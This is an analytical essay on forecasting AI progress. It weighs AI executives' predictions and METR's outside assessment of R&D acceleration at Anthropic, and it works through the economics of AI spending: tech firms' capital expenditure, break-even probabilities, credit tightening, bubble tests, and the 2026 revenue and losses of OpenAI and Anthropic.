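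The rival account is that executives know more than outsiders because they use models the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could support a case for one jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models make that story untenable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since insiders had been saying much the same thing in public for some time.

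Todd found that AI company leaders predicted progress over the 18 months to October 2026 more accurately than people with nothing to sell. Leaders were slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that leaders' forecasts reflect inside knowledge and aren't only a way to promote their companies. Someone who predicts rapid progress every year will look accurate when progress is fast, and 18 months is too short to tell whether leaders had foresight or were just repeating their usual prediction.

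Inside knowledge should also help much more with predicting what a model can do than with predicting how fast hospitals or insurers will adopt it. Amodei's prediction about code looks like a misjudgment of adoption, and Altman has admitted to a similar one. In *Je pense que j'avais tort, nous avons tous été trop ambitieux* (2026), on the French site Developpez.com, he says he had expected rapid disruption once GPT-4 arrived in 2023, and he blames the inertia of the economy. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) and Schwartz (2026), in *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, report similar retreats on jobs. Altman sells the technology, so he has an interest in blaming inertia, but surveys of firms and workers do show shallow adoption.

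Insiders can misjudge even their own progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR thought the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The figures measure different things, and faster work doesn't speed up model progress by the same amount, because quick experiments can still fail and researchers still have to wait for training runs. An executive who judged the pace of progress by how fast colleagues felt would therefore expect far too much.

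Companies sometimes have reasons to claim too little. A high estimate of the speed-up from AI may please investors, but it is awkward for a company that has promised extra precautions above a certain level. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below twofold, according to Brinsa. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible but implied a wider margin below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

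### Why one discount factor misleads

Todd suggests multiplying the wait that AI company leaders predict by one to three. If you had assumed that whatever they said would happen in six months would take six to 18 months, you would have done pretty well.

OpenAI's prediction of an AI research intern came true on time, at least by OpenAI's own definition. If other predictions are allowed up to three times as long as stated, Amodei's three to six months for AI to write 90% of code becomes three to 18 months, ending in September 2026. Google's figure of 50% suggests that the industry missed even that later date. Altman's 12 months for his prediction about AI agents becomes 12 to 36 months, so it can't be judged a miss before January 2028.

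Leaders often predict capability and deployment in the same sentence, which makes their forecasts hard to correct. For example, an executive might say in January 2027 that within a year AI will draft commercial leases as well as a lawyer, and that landlords will use it for most of their leases. A forecaster who doubles the wait would expect both by January 2029. If the ability arrives on time, in January 2028, but landlords take until 2035 to adopt it, the corrected forecast is a year too late for capability and six years too early for deployment. A multiplier averaged over many such statements may look reasonable but be wrong for nearly every one of them.

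A multiplier also assumes that the event will happen eventually, and it doesn't help when the predicted date keeps moving. If a leader says "within a year" in January 2024, tripling the wait gives January 2027. If the leader says the same thing in January 2025, tripling gives January 2028, so the corrected date has moved back a year, just as the original did. It seems better to decide first which quantity a leader is talking about, then discount claims about test performance lightly and give dates for adoption very little weight.

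### METR's assessment at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can check some of what executives say they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it from August to October, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

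Most of the team settled on roughly double the earlier pace for well-specified tasks, but 1.3 or three times that pace would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's benchmark estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

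Readers can't settle such questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, and anyone worried about the pace of AI has reason to be glad that rivals didn't get this information. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. METR partly guarded against this by securing the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it.

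METR has no stake in Anthropic's sales and its verdict is informed, but the public has little of the evidence behind it. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Evaluators usually get limited information and access. For a September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic, a questionnaire and one interview. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

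Reviewers can find weak evidence even with limited access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR criticised the size and framing of the staff survey used to support the report, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but based on other evidence.

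### What companies could disclose

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies, because they rarely make structured, standardised claims that anyone could verify or falsify. She is writing about safety, but the companies' predictions about a "research intern" and "90% of code" have the same problem.

Companies could fix much of this without revealing how they train their models. They could publish when each new model became available to most employees and how it scored on a fixed set of tests. METR found those dates useful at Anthropic, because a model may speed up research long before its release, or without ever being released. Companies could also report how often agents succeed on a random sample of real tasks, and how often a person has to step in. For staff surveys, METR recommends larger samples, different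 framing and finer answer options.

Some evidence will remain too sensitive to publish. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena might let legislators see the full assessment without giving it to competitors. A company could also release the figures it had redacted after a year or two, when rivals would gain less from them but readers could still check whether the company's claims had been accurate.

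OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, but "less" could mean almost any amount. OpenAI could make the target testable by stating now what kind of projects the system must complete, how often it must succeed, how much help it may have and which outside organisation will judge the result. This would be consistent with OpenAI's position, as it has said that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

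## What does heavy investment in AI tell a forecaster?

The largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. This is good evidence that they expect strong demand for computing power over the next few years, but much weaker evidence about when AI will match people at most work, because a company can sensibly spend this much even if it thinks AI is unlikely to do so. The spending also buys the computing power that AI progress depends on, so forecasters need to track it even if the investors turn out to be wrong.

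### How much the largest companies spend

*Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up what four American companies expect to spend on it this year:

| Company | Forecast for 2026 made in January | Forecast for 2026 made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
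| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | about $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

News reports confirm the October figures for Amazon and Microsoft (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*) and for Meta (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Alphabet repeated its range on its October earnings call. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

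Broader estimates are higher. Gerut cites an S&P Global analyst who expects spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. JPMorgan estimates that worldwide AI spending will be $900 billion in 2026, according to Gulf Times' *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections* (2026).

Some of the four companies' spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. When Meta first gave guidance for 2026, it said the increase in spending would support its core business as well as its superintelligence work.

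### Spending as a forecast backed by money

A company that builds a data centre loses money if nobody needs it, a risk people don't take when they only predict AGI. Sarma and colleagues at RAND therefore treat investment by four big technology firms as an implicit forecast, and a more serious one than those made during earlier AI booms. The largest single project of the 1980s boom was Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge for computers. It received roughly $500 million over a decade, an amount the four firms together spend every six hours at this year's rate.

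Sarma and colleagues also give reasons to discount this forecast. The companies with the largest investments often make the boldest claims about AI, so the same belief may drive both. A forecaster who treats the spending as confirmation of the claims would then count that belief twice. Companies may also spend because they fear the consequences of a competitor succeeding first, regardless of how likely they think success is. A handful of very rich companies have few other places to invest this much money at comparable returns, so the totals partly reflect how concentrated the industry is.

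Heavy investment can also reflect expected demand for AI rather than expected progress in its capabilities. Fitzgerald found no mentions of superintelligence by Amazon or Alphabet on the October earnings calls. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, instead said that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. These are forecasts of deployment, and they could come true even if AI systems became only slightly better than today's. But AI developers such as OpenAI are among the biggest customers for computing power, so their optimism about AGI indirectly affects these forecasts.

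Spending on AI equipment implies a forecast of demand only for as long as the equipment will last. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. A server bought in 2026 therefore has to earn back its cost by about 2032. Buying it makes sense only if customers want it during those years, so the purchase is no evidence about 2045.

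Contracts are better evidence of future spending than annual guidance, which a company can change every quarter. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year. Some of those contracts may let it cancel or postpone purchases, but canceling would usually cost more than lowering its guidance.

### How small a chance can justify the spending

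Suppose a company can invest 100. If transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did) arrives in time, the company gets back 1,000. Otherwise it gets back 60. If p is the probability that transformative AI arrives, the company breaks even on average when

1,000p + 60(1 − p) = 100

which gives p = 40/940, or about 4%. A board that is 95% sure transformative AI *won't* arrive in time would still come out ahead on average by investing. So would a board that is 95% sure it will. Seeing the investment tells an outsider only that the board's probability is probably above 4%.

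Even this minimum depends heavily on the invented payoffs:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.3% |
| The investment returns 90, not 60, if transformative AI doesn't arrive | 1.1% |
| The investment returns 300, not 1,000, if it does | 17% |
| A company that doesn't invest loses 500 of its existing business if transformative AI arrives | 2.8% |
| The company could earn 10% a year elsewhere, and must wait five years for its return | 11% |

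The fourth row quantifies the fear of falling behind. This fear makes the company more willing to invest without making it think transformative AI is any more likely. If ordinary demand for cloud computing alone would return 110, the company should invest even if it thinks transformative AI is impossible. This argument from ordinary demand seems close to the one Amazon and Microsoft make to their shareholders.

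Borrowing can lower the minimum too. Lenders might provide 80 of the 100 and be able to claim only the project's own assets if it fails. If the project then returns 60, the lenders get all of it and the owners lose 20, instead of the 40 they would have lost if they had funded the whole project. Ignoring interest, the owners now break even at a 2.2% chance of success. The lenders get back only their 80 if the project returns 1,000, and lose 20 if it returns 60. They therefore care much more than the owners about the bad outcome, which makes their terms a useful check on the borrowers' optimism.

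### From optimism to computing power

An AI forecast, unlike most forecasts, can affect what it predicts. If investors expect rapid progress, they fund developers, who spend the money on chips and data centres and use the extra computing power to train better models. Better models then make the next round of investors more optimistic. Sarma and colleagues call this *reflexivity*.

*Scaling laws* describe how a model's error rate falls as the resources used to train it grow. Each doubling of computing power and data cuts the error by roughly the same fraction. If that fraction is 5%, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, cut the error by 40%, and cutting the remaining error by another 40% takes another thousandfold increase. Steady gains therefore require computing power that keeps multiplying. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has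 grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. However, the error in a scaling law measures how well a model predicts its data, and nobody has a reliable formula for predicting useful abilities from it.

Spending can therefore stay enormous and still support less growth than before. In the S&P Global forecast that Gerut cites, spending rises 96% this year but only 52% next year. Cheaper computing and better training methods can make up some of the difference.

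Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast becoming a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and he expected this to continue. The semiconductor industry later built its technology roadmaps around the trend, and Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Makers of chip-printing machines could work out when their customers would need the next generation, and chip companies knew they would fall behind if they missed the date.

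AI has no roadmap as precise as Moore's law, which gave engineers a numerical target. A chip designer or power company can't work out what to build from a forecast like "AGI by 2030". The closest equivalent is probably the expected growth in computing power, which chipmakers, utilities and data-centre builders all use in their plans. Investors who believe in AI progress can fund that growth, but they can't make the scaling laws hold. If larger models stopped improving, further spending on scale would raise costs without producing better models.

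### What happened when credit tightened

The same feedback can run in reverse, and part of it began to do so in autumn 2026. The four companies' combined *free cash flow*, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. Companies increasingly need to borrow to spend on this scale. Oracle, for instance, raised $43 billion of debt in its 2026 financial year (Gibson, 2026, *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*).

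Lenders then became more cautious. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the financing of data centres, reports that worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Bond sales are irregular, so two months are weak evidence of a trend, but bond prices fell too. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%. By mid-October investors demanded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). At that point bond investors put the chance that CoreWeave would default above 60%, according to New York Times figures that Parekh cites. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's moves irrational.

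CoreWeave's business has a weakness that doesn't depend on how good AI becomes. It leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents the computing capacity to customers on shorter contracts. If the price of computing capacity has fallen when those contracts end, CoreWeave still owes rent on the buildings.

Companies further along the supply chain also showed signs of strain. Nscale, another company that rents out AI computing, had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, compared with nearly 500,000 planned. SB Energy, which needs $174 billion to build what it has promised its customers, put its stock market listing on hold. It has not finished a data centre, and most of its contracted revenue is due from OpenAI, which is also one of its backers. A customer's investment in its own supplier is poor evidence that anyone else expects demand.

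Strong borrowers could still raise money easily. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports record corporate bond sales in the same month, and the technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October alone. According to *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (金融界, 2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities warned clients that even these companies might eventually be affected, but didn't forecast an imminent credit crunch. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) found Wall Street divided over whether the October warnings were another false alarm. So far, credit has tightened mainly for weaker companies.

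It is also hard to tell how much tight credit has reduced the supply of computing power. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A shortage of money could cause such delays, but so could slow grid connections and local opposition. Parekh cites a count of at least 47 large data-centre projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked this year.

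How much a credit squeeze would slow AI depends on whether it cuts training computing power once or slows its growth. Suppose that this computing power would otherwise grow fivefold a year, in line with the trend since 2010. If tight credit cuts it by 25% once and growth then resumes at the old rate, developers reach each later level about two months late. But if growth slows permanently to twofold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 years instead of 2.9. A forecaster should therefore react much less to a bad quarter than to evidence that growth has slowed. Even if growth does slow, computing power is only one source of progress. Developers short of money would turn towards more efficient methods, and they might cut the computing they sell to customers before they cut training.

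### Testing for a bubble

Falling bond prices revived the question of whether AI is in a financial bubble. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, treat the price of an asset as the sum of two parts:

P = F + B

F is the fundamental value, what the asset's expected future cash is worth today, and B is the bubble. People pay for B only because they expect to resell it for more. Suppose investors want a 10% annual return and think the bubble has a 20% chance of bursting each year, leaving B worth nothing. B must then grow by 37.5% in every year it survives, since 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.1. Investors can therefore have a reason to buy even when they know the price is too high.

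Nobody can observe a company's fundamental value (F) directly, so Wang and Chen propose combining five kinds of evidence. Researchers would first separate companies that earn money from AI or spend money on it from those that only talk about it. They would then estimate each company's fundamental value under several scenarios, look for explosive growth in its share price, measure hype and share issuance, and check whether data centres can earn back what they cost.

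The test for explosive growth is the most precise of these. In simplified form, it fits the equation

Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where y is the price (or a measure such as price divided by sales), Δy is its latest change and ε is random noise. For an ordinary share, the size of the next change hardly depends on the current price, so β is close to zero. If β is clearly positive, the price grows faster the higher it gets. Researchers repeat the test over many periods to find out when the explosive growth started and stopped.

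Explosive growth in a company's *profits* can produce the same pattern without a bubble. This is a serious problem for identifying a bubble in AI, because some of the growth is real. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took in $75.2 billion from data centres in a single quarter. Comparing prices with estimates of fundamental value would help, but those estimates depend on guesses about profit margins many years from now.

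Wang and Chen describe a research design but don't run any of these tests. They judge the existing evidence qualitatively and conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". As of May 2026, they saw the greatest risk in private AI developers with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They saw less in the big listed infrastructure companies, which have large revenues.

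This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it would be wrong to cite it as a test result. It fits events in the autumn, when data-centre developers were among the first to struggle. Wang and Chen had also written in May that theories of credit-driven bubbles would become relevant if AI spending came to depend heavily on debt, and by October that spending was becoming more dependent on debt.

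### Why a bubble can coexist with real progress

Investors can be right about what AI will be able to do and still lose money by paying too much for it. Imagine that ten companies each build a data centre for $10 billion, expecting to rent it out for $3 billion a year. The AI models perform as well as everyone hoped, but so much capacity is available that rents fall to $1 billion a year. All ten companies lose money, while their customers get excellent AI at a third of the expected price.

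Investors can also misjudge when demand will arrive. Telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre around 2000 than anyone needed, and many of their investors lost heavily, but the fibre proved useful later. AI chips age much faster than fibre, so today's investors have less time for demand to catch up.

Prices can rise and fall like a bubble even when investors behave sensibly. Wang and Chen cite a model by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, in which nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be. That uncertainty raises the value of shares in its makers, because the gains could be enormous and the losses are limited. As the technology spreads, its risks start to affect the whole economy, and investors can no longer avoid them by holding other shares as well. They then demand higher returns, which can push prices down even though the technology has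 succeeded.

A crash in AI shares would be weak evidence that AI systems are less capable than people thought, because a fall in a developer's share price doesn't change what its models can do. It would be a better reason to expect slower progress afterwards, since developers would have less to spend on computing. But this effect would be limited, because when a data-centre company goes bankrupt, its chips usually keep running for a new owner, who may rent them out more cheaply.

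### Reading forecasts from share prices

Share prices seem to offer a forecast from thousands of people with money at stake. The simplest way to extract it uses the formula

D/P = r − g

where D is the dividend, P is the share price, r is the annual return that investors require and g is the growth rate they expect for ever. A share that costs 100 and pays 2 has a yield of 2%. If investors require 8%, they must expect growth of 6%.

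However, nobody knows what return investors require. If it is 7%, the same price implies growth of only 5%. An outsider can't tell from a high price whether investors expect rapid growth or will accept a low return. Economists call this the *joint hypothesis problem*, because every test of whether a price is right also tests an assumption about required returns.

Share prices also reflect expected profits, which AI progress can reduce. Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, but its shares fell almost 13% in a day, the worst fall in the company's history. Total revenue and earnings had missed expectations, and investors were worried that AI was drawing people away from Google's search engine. A forecaster who took the fall as a sign of slower AI progress would have drawn almost the opposite of the right conclusion.

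Executives and shareholders can also disagree about the same spending. Meta's shares fell 15% over October, which Gulf Times attributes to the company's plans for faster spending in 2027. Capital expenditure reflects what a company's managers believe, so it is worth checking whether investors agree before treating it as the market's view.

### Reading forecasts from interest rates

Interest rates could be a better guide to AI's effect on the whole economy. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and companies that expect rapid growth want to borrow to build for it. Both push up *real* interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A standard formula in growth theory, the Ramsey rule, says

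r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures people's impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1.5 and expected growth of 1.5%, the real rate is 3.25%. If everyone expected AI to raise growth to 10%, the real rate would be 16%. Expecting a catastrophe would also push rates up, since people who don't expect to survive have little reason to save. On this argument, long-term real rates in the low single digits mean that investors as a whole don't expect AI to transform the economy soon, for better or worse.

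The relevant yields are those on safe government bonds, ideally ones protected against inflation. Investors demanded 15% from CoreWeave because they feared that the company wouldn't pay them back, so a forecaster would be wrong to take that yield as a sign of expected growth.

Real rates are also a crude measure of what people expect from AI, because government borrowing and central bank policy affect them too. If most of the gains from AI went to a small group, ordinary savers would have no reason to save less. Rates could also rise because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, whether or not those data centres produce growth.

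The biggest doubt is whether investors who expect an AI boom can move long-term rates. Suppose a fund manager is sure that AI will transform the economy in eight years, and bets that rates will rise. If other investors don't agree until the seventh year, the fund may lose money for six years, and its clients may leave before then. Few people make bets like that, so we may learn little from today's rates about what the best-informed investors believe. Low rates are still some evidence that explosive growth isn't widely expected, but the majority can be wrong, as most forecasters were about the recent gains in mathematics.

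## What do revenue and losses show about the maturity of AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic took in about $27 billion between July and September 2026, so many customers find AI worth paying for at today's prices. OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue. But losses are weak evidence of whether the technology works, because a company can make money on every customer and still lose money overall by spending more than that on training its next model.

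### Results for the third quarter

OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so its results reach the public through reporters who have seen investor documents. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report on the latest quarter, and *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) gives more detail. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it went public in November, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The Anthropic figures below are unaudited and come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

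| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Operating result | loss of about $13.5 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |
| Net result | not reported | loss of $23.3 billion |

An *operating* result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. An *adjusted* operating result leaves out some of those costs, and each company chooses which. OpenAI leaves out share-based pay, worth $2.6 billion in the quarter, and the table's $13.5 billion adds it back. Anthropic also leaves out share-based pay, along with about $2 billion for a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations. Paying employees in shares uses no cash, but it is still a cost to existing owners because it reduces their share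 of the company.

Forecasts of profit therefore need to name the measure. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) predicted that Anthropic's profit would exceed $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic made more than $2 billion on the adjusted measure but had a loss on the ordinary operating measure.

### Losses that use no cash

Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion exceeds its revenue for the quarter, but nearly all of the loss is an accounting charge on *convertible notes*, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

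Suppose a start-up borrows $10 million and lets the lender take a million shares instead of repayment. If the share price rises from $10 to $30, the start-up owes something worth $30 million, and it may have to record a $20 million loss. The loss exists only because investors now think the company is worth more, and no money has left the company.

Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that sells data on private companies, puts Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $104 billion, of which $94.3 billion came from revaluing such notes and similar instruments. The operating loss over the same period was $1.3 billion, but operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

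Cash figures can also make a company look better off than it is. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on long-lived assets in the first half of the year because it has rented most of its computers. Payment for most of the computing capacity it has reserved will come due later.

OpenAI's 2025 loss varies sevenfold depending on the measure. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts that show an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion, on revenue of $13.1 billion. But OpenAI used $8.5 billion of cash that year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). The cash figure is more useful for estimating how soon OpenAI will need more money, while the operating loss is a better starting point for judging whether its prices cover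 its costs.

### Annualised revenue and the missing $20 billion

The annualised revenue that AI companies report is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. An earlier Anthropic figure of $65 billion therefore meant about $5.4 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

A fast-growing company's annualised revenue is far larger than its sales in any actual year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35 billion.

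September may also have been an unusual month. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. This implies sales of about $4.2 billion that month. Revenue for the whole quarter was $10 billion, so July and August averaged only about $2.9 billion each. New models may explain the jump, but one month can't show whether sales will keep rising, stay at the new level or fall back.

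In September, several news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, which was $20 billion more than under the company's own accounting. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) traces the difference to how OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners such as cloud providers. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Claude, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, which is *gross* accounting. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is *net* accounting. Investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so someone recalculated OpenAI's revenue using gross accounting and got $70 billion.

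Both methods follow American accounting rules. Suppose the provider keeps $25 of the $100 and the developer's other costs are $60:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Costs | $85 | $60 |
| Profit | $15 | $15 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 15% | 20% |

The gross method makes the developer look bigger and the net method makes it look more profitable, though it has earned the same $15.

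On the published figures, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's. If gross accounting raised OpenAI's quarterly revenue by the same proportion as its annualised revenue (from 50 to 70, or 40%), OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would have been $14 billion and Anthropic's lead would shrink to about 21%.

Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that people took the discrepancy as an admission that AI companies' businesses were weaker than their leaders had claimed. The discrepancy is poor evidence of that, because changing the accounting method changes neither profit nor cash. People can fairly complain, however, that a $70 billion figure circulated for weeks without a label. Even with the lower figure, the two companies have already passed the $90 billion that superforecasters expected by December.

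### The cost of serving customers and the cost of training

A developer *serves* a customer by running a finished model on the customer's request, and each request uses computing power. The developer pays for *training* before the first sale, and that cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model. *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of serving.

The hypothetical developer below trains one model each year and sells it the next. Serving the model costs a third of sales, so the gross margin is 67%. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

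| Year | Sales | Serving | Training the next model | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 16 | −8 |
| 4 | 48 | 16 | 16 | +16 |

Each model the company puts on sale earns twice what it cost to train. The company's losses still grow through year 3 because each new model costs four times as much to train as the last. In year 4, it stops increasing its training budget and makes a large profit. An outsider who saw only the first three years of losses might conclude that the product didn't work.

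Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic in 2025. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation that draws partly on press leaks, gives a gross margin of 40% and training costs of $4.1 billion. On revenue of $4.6 billion, that margin is about $1.8 billion, which would cover less than half of the training costs and leave nothing for salaries.

The 2026 figures give only a rough lower limit for Anthropic's gross margin. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure for training and serving combined. Even if all of it had gone on serving, 42% of revenue would have been left. The true gross margin could still be lower than 42%, because Anthropic's revenue includes the cut that cloud providers keep. Sacra also warns that comparing revenue with computing costs does not establish a gross margin.

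This defence of AI companies' losses assumes that training is optional, which may not be true. In the example, suppose a rival releases a better model early in year 4 and sales come to $18 billion instead of $48 billion. After serving costs, the third model earns $12 billion, less than the $16 billion it cost to train. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which is better. A developer with such customers has to keep training models just to retain them, so an investor should treat at least part of the training budget as a running cost.

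If AI developers lose money because their rivals' models are also good, their losses reflect competition and are not evidence that AI is immature. Airlines, for example, have lost money for years at a time while flying aircraft that worked well.

### How much revenue would pay for the data centres?

Most of the spending on data centres is by larger companies than these two, so the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic cover only part of the question of whether AI pays. A simple calculation gives a sense of the scale. Take $730 billion, roughly what the four largest spenders plan for 2026, and assume that three quarters of it is for AI. That is $547.5 billion. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, so with a life of five years the annual charge is

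547.5 / 5 = $109.5 billion

Next, treat the data-centre owners and the AI developers as one business, and suppose that these charges should take up no more than 40% of what final customers pay. The other 60% has to cover electricity, staff, research and profit. The required revenue is then

109.5 / 0.4 = about $274 billion a year

| Change to the assumptions | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
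| None | $274 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $456 billion |
| Charges limited to 30% of revenue | $365 billion |
| The same spending is repeated every year | $1,369 billion once the charges have built up |

The last row matters most for a forecaster. The $274 billion covers only what the companies buy in 2026. If they spend the same amount every year, 2027 adds a second set of charges, and after five years they are paying off five sets at once. Each year's charges then equal that year's spending, whether equipment lasts three years or five.

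Actual sales are far below all of these figures. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $108 billion a year. Their latest annualised figures add up to $131 billion, though that sum mixes net and gross accounting. Both totals are less than half of $274 billion. Starting from $108 billion, the two companies would pass $274 billion in about seven months at the third quarter's growth rate, or in more than two years at 10% a quarter.

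Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to close the gap would count much of the same money twice. When a customer pays Anthropic $100, about $58 goes on computing and infrastructure, much of it to cloud companies. Adding their revenue to Anthropic's could therefore make $100 of demand look like as much as $158. Adding Nvidia's chip sales would be a bigger mistake, because those are part of the spending that the revenue is supposed to pay for.

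Some of the cloud companies' revenue comes from investors in AI companies rather than from AI customers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, more than the $13.1 billion OpenAI took in from its own customers. Investors, including Microsoft, covered the difference, so investment in OpenAI funded some of the apparent demand for Microsoft's computers.

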